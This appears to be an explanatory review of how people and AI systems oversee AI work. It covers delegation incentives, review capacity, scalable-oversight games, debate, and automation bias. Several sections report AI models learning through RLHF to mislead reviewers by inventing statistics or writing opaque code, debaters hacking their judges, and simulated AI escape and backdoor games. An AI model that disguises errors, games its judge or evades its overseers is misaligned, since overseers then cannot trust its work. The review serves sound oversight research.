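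A worker who uses AI often decides whether to hand over a task and how hard to check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models both choices. In its main example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution, which bears 30% of the worker's effort costs.

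In one example, a worker cannot spot the AI's errors at all and would need 2 units of effort to do the task by hand. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 from this but saves 2, so the worker delegates, while the institution loses 2.6 and saves 0.6. This happens without anyone being biased or misinformed, because the worker has less to lose from a failure than the institution does.

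A better AI can lead to worse results. A colleague who is just as poor at spotting errors but needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand won't delegate, because the loss of 1.4 exceeds the effort saved. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 and the colleague delegates too, so success on those tasks falls from 75% to 70%. Workers who are good at finding the AI's errors delegate and check its work, and both they and the institution can gain.

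In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can also move the worker abruptly from doing every task by hand to delegating every task. The worker's gain changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either none or all. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if each additional delegated task carries a larger penalty than the last, but that excessive delegation remains. Rewards for visible checking reduce it, while tight time limits push workers to check less or to delegate.

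They use data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases to show how an institution could estimate the model's quantities from its own records. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases alone and in 39.5% with the AI's output, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. They infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, but this figure is only an illustration because the clinician with the AI outperformed the AI alone by just one case.

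### When the reviewer has the wrong error rate

A reviewer who shares the employer's goals will also check less as errors become rarer, and may be right to. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a reviewer who minimises the total time a task takes, including the time other people later spend dealing with missed errors. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, while a missed error takes someone ten hours to deal with. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, the reviewer checks just long enough to leave 0.85% of outputs wrong, whatever the AI's original error rate. The catch rate is therefore about 92% when the AI errs 10% of the time, 58% when it errs 2% of the time, and zero at 0.85%. The employer would want the catch rate to fall in this model, so a falling catch rate is not in itself evidence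 that oversight has failed. If a missed error takes a thousand hours to deal with instead of ten, checking is worth the time down to an error rate of about 0.008%.

This reviewer has to know the error rate. One who thinks it is a tenth of its true value either lets through ten times as many errors or stops checking. Learning the rate is also slow, because someone must audit 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%. Reviewers who have stopped checking won't gather that evidence. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about AI affect their effort, de Véricourt and Gurkan showed mathematically that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

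Lijo tested some of his predictions on AI reviewers in October 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from companies' filings, and the experimenter put one wrong figure into some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs. It could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

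In 120 reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. At 2%, reviewers made no lookups in three in four reviews. At 5%, they checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or above they did so in every review. Average checking rose with the error rate, as predicted. Lijo hypothesised that each reviewer would check a little more as the rate rose, but this was wrong, because reviewers made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

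In another part of the experiment, 30% of briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it always checked, and no wrong figure got through. Lijo had also expected a reviewer that trusted the drafts too much to accept more errors even after looking at the relevant figures. That hypothesis also failed, because the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo could not test another hypothesis, about how people overstate an AI's reliability, because Haiku made no mistakes of its own.

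The result shows that checking can collapse without boredom or fatigue. Any reviewer that weighs the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error can behave this way, so replacing a person with an AI reviewer that has the same beliefs and needs the same effort to check would not solve the problem. People may respond similarly. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than recruiters with worse AI.

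But the experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers lose vigilance on their own, because the reviewer was following a price list in its instructions. When it was told nothing about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 drafts and found nothing to correct, which a bored person would be unlikely to do. An employer can leave the price list out of an AI's instructions, but human reviewers will still have reasons to save effort. The study also tested only one model and included almost no errors at the lowest error rates, so it provides little evidence about the human tendency to miss rare targets.

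### More work than reviewers can read

Even a reviewer who needs no incentive has limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as an inequality requiring that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs not exceed the time reviewers have. Better AI can push the workload past this limit by increasing the number of items. If AI triples the applications to an agency while halving the share that are harmful, the agency has one and a half times as many harmful applications to catch.

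Suppose an office used to receive 1,000 applications a month, 20 of them harmful, and its staff had just enough time to review them all and catch 90% of the harmful ones, so 2 got through. Now it receives 3,000, of which 30 are harmful. If the staff review 1,000 chosen at random as carefully as before, they catch 9 on average and let 21 through. With three times the staff, the office would review them all and let 3 through, still more than before. If the original staff instead spread their hours over all 3,000, they might catch more or fewer than 9, depending on how quickly the catch rate falls when they hurry.

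Naito proves that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the staff delays that point by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the workload helps more. The mathematics is sound, but Naito has not measured how fast either quantity grows, and the result no longer holds if capacity can grow by the same percentage as the workload. He also restricts the argument to places where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, which excludes a hospital that controls its own caseload. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the increase to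 AI drafting.

Reviewers can fall behind well before they are busy all the time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats requests for human approval as a queue. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of five minutes per request, and arrivals and review times vary randomly as in the standard queueing model. A request waits about 5 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, 45 minutes if busy 90% of the time, and more than eight hours at 99%. When requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can answer them, the expected wait grows without limit. If an agent has already acted, a decision about whether to undo the action is useless once it can no longer be undone. *SARC* therefore requires the system to refuse an action when no reviewer can respond in time.

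Sending reviewers fewer requests can also make them more effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety is highest when the system refers only some of the risky actions to them. Referring more actions uses up attention the reviewer needs for the most dangerous ones.

Unlike a patent office, a company that runs its own agents can limit their work to what its reviewers can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will instead deploy unchecked work, because the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result. If that is right, a company that limits its agents in this way gives up more output each year.

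## Theory and tests of overseeing a more capable system

A motivated reviewer with plenty of time can still approve bad work. Suppose a developer reads every line of a change that a coding agent has made to a payment system. The code is tidy and passes its tests, but if two payments arrive at the same instant, both can spend the same money. A developer who has never seen this kind of fault is unlikely to notice it, even after ten readings. If a reviewer's full effort catches only 20% of errors, better incentives can't raise the catch rate above 20%.

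An overseer can sometimes judge the work of a more capable system, because checking work can be much easier than doing it. Someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers, usually with AI help, supervise more capable systems. Many try to make checking easier, for example by having a second AI system point out flaws in the first system's work.

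### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the effect of a capability gap by having AI models play against each other. A Guard tries to keep control, and a Houdini, usually the more capable of the two, tries to escape it. Each model gets an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do for their results. If the Houdini's rating is d points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

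1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The Guard wins 50% of the time with no gap, 24% at a gap of 200, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

These gaps are in skill at one game, and general capability increases that skill only within a certain range. Engels and colleagues model the relation as a line with three segments. Below some level of general capability, a player is hopeless at the game and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill. At a second, higher level, the player has mastered the game and the line is flat again, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. If α is 0.5 for both sides, a general gap of 400 becomes a gap of only 200 in the game, and an otherwise evenly matched Guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%. Once the Guard and the Houdini have both mastered a game, the Houdini gains no advantage from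 becoming more capable.

They checked this shape on a simple counting game, then fitted lines to four games meant to resemble oversight. They used those lines to predict how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general capability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
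| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher score doesn't show that oversight works better in Debate.

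The 10% figure for code is less alarming than it looks. It comes from the fitted lines, which assume that neither side's skill levels off. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards. More capable models won more often as attackers because more of their backdoors worked, but working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to deceive the Guard.

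All the overseers were AI models, so none of these rates describes human overseers. The measure of general capability was also rough, because it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, and so partly reflects what people like. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a system pursuing its own goals may show more skill.

### Chains of overseers

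Nested oversight might work when the capability gap is too wide for a single overseer. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the gap in general capability is 400 points and each point adds one point of skill at the game. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal capability are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. A chain of two 200-point steps succeeds only 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the task instead favours the overseer, so that a Guard is 400 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal capability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. A chain helps only if the task favours the overseer to begin with, and even then adding too many steps lowers the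 chance of success.

The predictions in the table already use the best number of steps for each game. They also treat the steps as independent, although Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. If the first checker misses a flaw in the second, that flaw could affect every later check and make the chain weaker than the product of the steps' success rates suggests.

### Training a system to win approval

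A capability gap becomes more dangerous if training teaches the system to exploit it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. This rewards outputs that look correct to the raters, whether or not they are correct.

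If a system makes errors at rate p, and reviewers catch a share q of those errors and approve everything else, they approve a share 1 − pq of outputs. The system can raise that share by making fewer errors, which lowers p, or by making its errors harder to spot, which lowers q. At p = 10% and q = 90%, reviewers approve 91% of outputs. Lowering the error rate by one percentage point adds 0.9 points of approval, while lowering the catch rate by one point adds only 0.1. At p = 50% and q = 30%, the same changes add 0.3 and 0.5 points. Training therefore favours disguising errors over avoiding them when the task is hard for the system and the reviewers are weak. Which one the system learns also depends on which is easier to learn, and a system that cannot find the right answer can only learn disguise.

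Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then they asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

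After the model was trained, reviewers' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the model's outputs were hardly more often correct. Reviewers also accepted many more of the wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Fall in the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% to 34.9% |
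| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% to 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% to 52.1% |

The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used their full three minutes on the stories both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most of them still made more mistakes after the training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the task), so the result did not come from a few gullible people. This is roughly the pattern the substitution test is meant to detect, although Wen and colleagues did not test experts or people with more time.

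The paper describes how the trained models got incorrect work past reviewers. The story model invented statistics and quotations, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote tangled code that reviewers could not follow, so they relied on tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

### What a later check found

For a time this was the standard example of ordinary training producing a misleading model. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length before giving it to the model. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. When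 they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for stories and the general reward model with a newer language model, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the language model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. In terms of the formula, the original model could not lower p because it could not read the story, so it could only lower q. However, access to the full text explains only part of the change. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

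Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies shorten inputs in this way, and that a reward model that isn't shown the story stands in for people who have no time to read it. The first point may be true of companies with little computing power, but in their original paper Wen's team had presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning the shortening.

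Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, so its evidence that hardworking reviewers accept more errors from a model trained against a weak judge still holds. Their critique also weakens the programming result less, because only about a third of the prompts were cut short, although a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The experiment no longer shows that RLHF done competently has this effect, but Chandna and colleagues still think it could, especially in future models.

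### A possible feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues propose that approval fatigue and training could reinforce each other without any developer intending it. A tired overseer quickly approves an agent's plans if they read fluently. The developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the next version on them. That version writes more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so overseers read even less, and their approvals become an even worse guide for the next round of training.

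The loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and their position paper does not measure any of its steps. The formula gives the idea some support, because the reward for making fewer errors is proportional to q. If nobody catches any errors, training on approvals does not reward the system for being right. But the reward for disguising errors is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the system gets better at the task for other reasons, such as training on problems with checkable answers.

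The loop also depends on developers treating approvals as proof of good work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue, which would test the hypothesis directly. Developers increasingly use AI feedback instead of human ratings, which would remove tired people from the loop but also remove one source of correction.

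### Debate before human judges

Debate is a form of scalable oversight that is meant to use the system's ability to help the overseer. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, the judge can recognise a flaw in an argument when the other side points it out, without having to find it alone.

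The best recent evidence that debate can help people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its five experiments involved 507 people in total and covered scientific and technical subjects that few non-specialists know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or paid for research into them and then lost interest. Participants chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

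Debate, which let participants hear objections, raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In another experiment, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

Even so, 57.6% is far from reliable. Guessing would score 50%, and a reviewer this accurate would miss about 42 of every 100 errors. After the debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, too few to rule out that they did no better than guessing. Their improvement was significant, but they started below chance. The debate group also finished about nine points ahead of the group with a single adviser, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small.

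When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A company could act on confident judgments and send the rest to a better check, if it had one.

Larger panels of judges are more accurate if the judges are right more often than not and err independently. If each were right 57.6% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 94% of the time. But a misleading argument is likely to fool many judges at once. Carro and colleagues found no gain from enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven. Discussion between human judges after the debate did not help either.

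AI judges gained less than people. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models could already answer most of the questions without debate, so this was a poor test of whether debate helps a judge that can't. The test may have been too easy for people, because the questions depended on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. Also, no specialist had checked the statements.

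### Debate as a reward, and judge hacking

The debaters in this experiment had not trained against their judges. A system that does may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for confident language or for views the judge already holds. Researchers call this judge hacking. It matters because one purpose of debate is to supply the reward in training, when the pressure to find such weaknesses is strongest.

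Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate under that pressure, with AI models in every role. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge scored answers on its own, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors and began to do worse at the mathematics. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and debate recovered 45% of the accuracy lost to weak supervision. This result depended on constraints that kept the model and the critic in balance. Without them, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead.

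According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and others found in 2026 that training with debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Voudouris and others showed theoretically that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and suggested varied juries as a defence.

Whether a critic helps depends on both the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's score, an average over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is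 the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the model for bad work. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure both differences before they rely on debate. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so developers can also save computation by leaving the rebuttals out.

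Nobody in these studies trained debaters against human judges, so the 57.6% comes from judges the debaters had not learned to exploit. Such training could raise the figure by teaching honest debaters to explain better, or lower it by teaching dishonest ones what people miss.

### When less oversight can be safe

People can't judge every action of a fast and capable agent, even with a good critic, so someone or something must choose which actions they see. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) give conditions under which the agent itself can make that choice. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either trusts it or oversees. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

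Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting alone, the human does not lose. This holds under two conditions. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as a single quantity shared by both players, called the potential. Second, being asked must not in itself benefit the human. Under the first condition, if the agent gains by acting alone, the potential rises. The human's total reward is the potential plus a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and by the second condition that part does not fall. So the human's total does not fall either.

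A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe way of playing exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight on its own without giving up safety.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the two rewards differ. If each player's reward can depart from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent acts alone. Here γ, a number below 1, is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. At γ = 0.99, κ = 0.1 allows a loss of up to 40. For comparison, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50 in one of the paper's experiments.

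That experiment gives some reason to think a less capable human can oversee a more capable agent. An agent that had learned an efficient route across a grid faced new patches of lava on that route. The simulated human did not know the way and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The pair still learned to reach the goal without touching the lava, and used oversight in about 28% of steps. In a second experiment, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the agent learned to ask the human at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The human was also simulated, this time by an AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a real person would stay alert between requests.

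In both experiments, the designers had marked the dangers in advance, and training penalised the agent for running into them. An overseer much less capable than the agent can still keep it safe if somebody can list the dangers beforehand, but the developer who could not see the fault in the payment code would not have known to list it.

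## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring machines

An overseer who can recognise an error may still miss it because their attention has drifted or the machine has raised no alarm. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1940s, mostly by giving volunteers something to monitor and changing the conditions. These experiments are well suited to testing the structural claim, because if similar people catch most errors under one set of conditions and few under another, the conditions explain the difference.

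### Long watches and rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens failed to notice German submarines. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved in small, regular jumps. People watched it for two hours and had to respond whenever the pointer made a double-length jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

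Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reviewed the 75 years of research that followed. They note that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive, as an employer might after missed errors, had no effect.

The clock test resembles only some kinds of oversight. A double jump is over in a moment, so anyone who glances away misses it. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when signals stay visible. A request for approval stays on the screen until the developer answers it, whereas a line in an agent's live log may scroll past in a second. The vigilance decrement is therefore a greater risk for people who watch agents work than for people who approve each action.

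Rare errors are a problem because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task resembling the inspection of X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

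Signal detection theory helps explain it by separating two things that affect how many targets people find. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a target from anything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report one. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves, with averages two standard deviations apart. If half of the requests are harmful, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by setting the criterion midway between the averages, and catches 84% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, making the fewest mistakes requires a much stricter criterion, and the reviewer catches about 10%.

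This reviewer's sensitivity has not changed. In 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, going back to the midway criterion would catch about seven more harmful requests but block about 157 more harmless ones. If missing a harmful deletion were 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the midway criterion would again be the best one. A company can therefore raise the catch rate by changing what it asks reviewers to minimise, as long as it accepts the false alarms. If sensitivity has fallen, using a more lenient criterion to catch the same share of errors produces even more false alarms.

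Researchers still disagree about whether people's sensitivity or their criterion changes during a long watch. A 1995 meta-analysis described by Klein and Feltmate found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that when people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity in the statistics. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think that dismissing every such finding goes too far. They also stress a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while.

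The low-prevalence effect can shrink when the task changes. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared. Many of those misses were apparently hasty key presses that people noticed just after making them. A developer who approves a deletion by mistake may also notice right away, but can't always undo it.

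The effect does occur in skilled work, however. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is stronger evidence for the structural case than experiments in which students look for tools, because these were experts doing their own job with real patients.

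### A machine that is nearly always right

Mackworth's volunteers had no help, but an overseer of AI usually watches a system that does the work well, and its good record can make the overseer less likely to notice failures. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 40 people flew a simple simulated aircraft in half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults, and they had to notice when it failed to deal with one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures, an effect the researchers called complacency.

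Complacency depends on having other work to do. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This could be an argument for employing full-time overseers, although Mackworth's results suggest that they would need frequent breaks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent is currently usually its overseer too, and has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish a task.

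Design can also reduce complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates these results on a computer, describes handing control back to the operator from time to time as a well-established way to help prevent complacency. A deliberately less reliable machine might also keep people alert, though few companies would want to buy one.

Automation bias can make people miss events that a machine fails to report, as well as follow its wrong recommendations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both effects on 80 students in another simulated flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and half also had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these, and students without it to 97%. When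 the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Students missed events the aid didn't announce because they relied on it to prompt them to look at the gauges. They followed bad recommendations because they either didn't check them or trusted them over the gauges. A coding agent can cause both kinds of error, by leaving the harmful part of a change out of its summary or by recommending a harmful command.

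### Whether experience protects

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that the structural case relies on heavily, Parasuraman and Manzey addressed the objection that students in a simulator may simply be bad overseers. They concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, that practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They also found automation bias in teams. But both problems could still be much smaller in experts, so the size of the difference matters.

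In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias among 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked, after seeing a category suggested by a supposed AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

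| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally when the system's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more often than not. The failure is partly structural by the substitution test, because a hospital that replaced its junior readers with senior ones would catch many more of the system's errors but still miss over half.

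The exact percentages probably don't apply to hospitals. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The percentages also compare performance with correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

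In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The readers had the skill to find most of these cancers, but the lack of a prompt led them to miss some.

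The bias may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the bias does extend to human advice, having a senior colleague check the work first could also mislead the next reviewer, at least when that colleague is wrong.

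### Training, accountability and a second person

Employers can more easily train their staff or add a reviewer than hire only people with decades of experience. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues tested both measures on students doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had not announced and to follow its bad recommendations. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer bad recommendations but did not help them notice unannounced events.

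This is a partial exception to the later review's conclusion about training. A recommendation gives a trained person something specific to doubt, but when the aid gives no alert, nothing reminds them to look. The awareness of automation bias that the EU AI Act asks suppliers to encourage could therefore help a recruiter question a strange ranking, but would do less to help them notice a good candidate the system had left off the list.

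Accountability worked better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This is good evidence that the students could have noticed more than they usually did, and it fits the incentive models, in which people check less when they gain little from checking. It also counts against the idea that nothing can improve a reviewer in a fixed job. But the students were accountable for a single session, and people may feel less pressure after hundreds of days without having to justify anything.

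Recent trials have tested whether doctors who know about the weaknesses of language models resist the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from 2025, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

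Doctors offered the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If all the cases were equally hard and the whole difference in first-choice diagnoses came from the three with faulty advice, these doctors were right about 62% of the time in those three. They either rejected much of the bad advice or never saw it, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

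Doctors in the trial still accepted some of the errors after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no group of untrained doctors for comparison. Without the course, the doctors might have accepted many more of the errors.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tried to direct doctors' attention to the doubtful cases. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three language models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the plausible range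 was 1.4 to 13.9 points.

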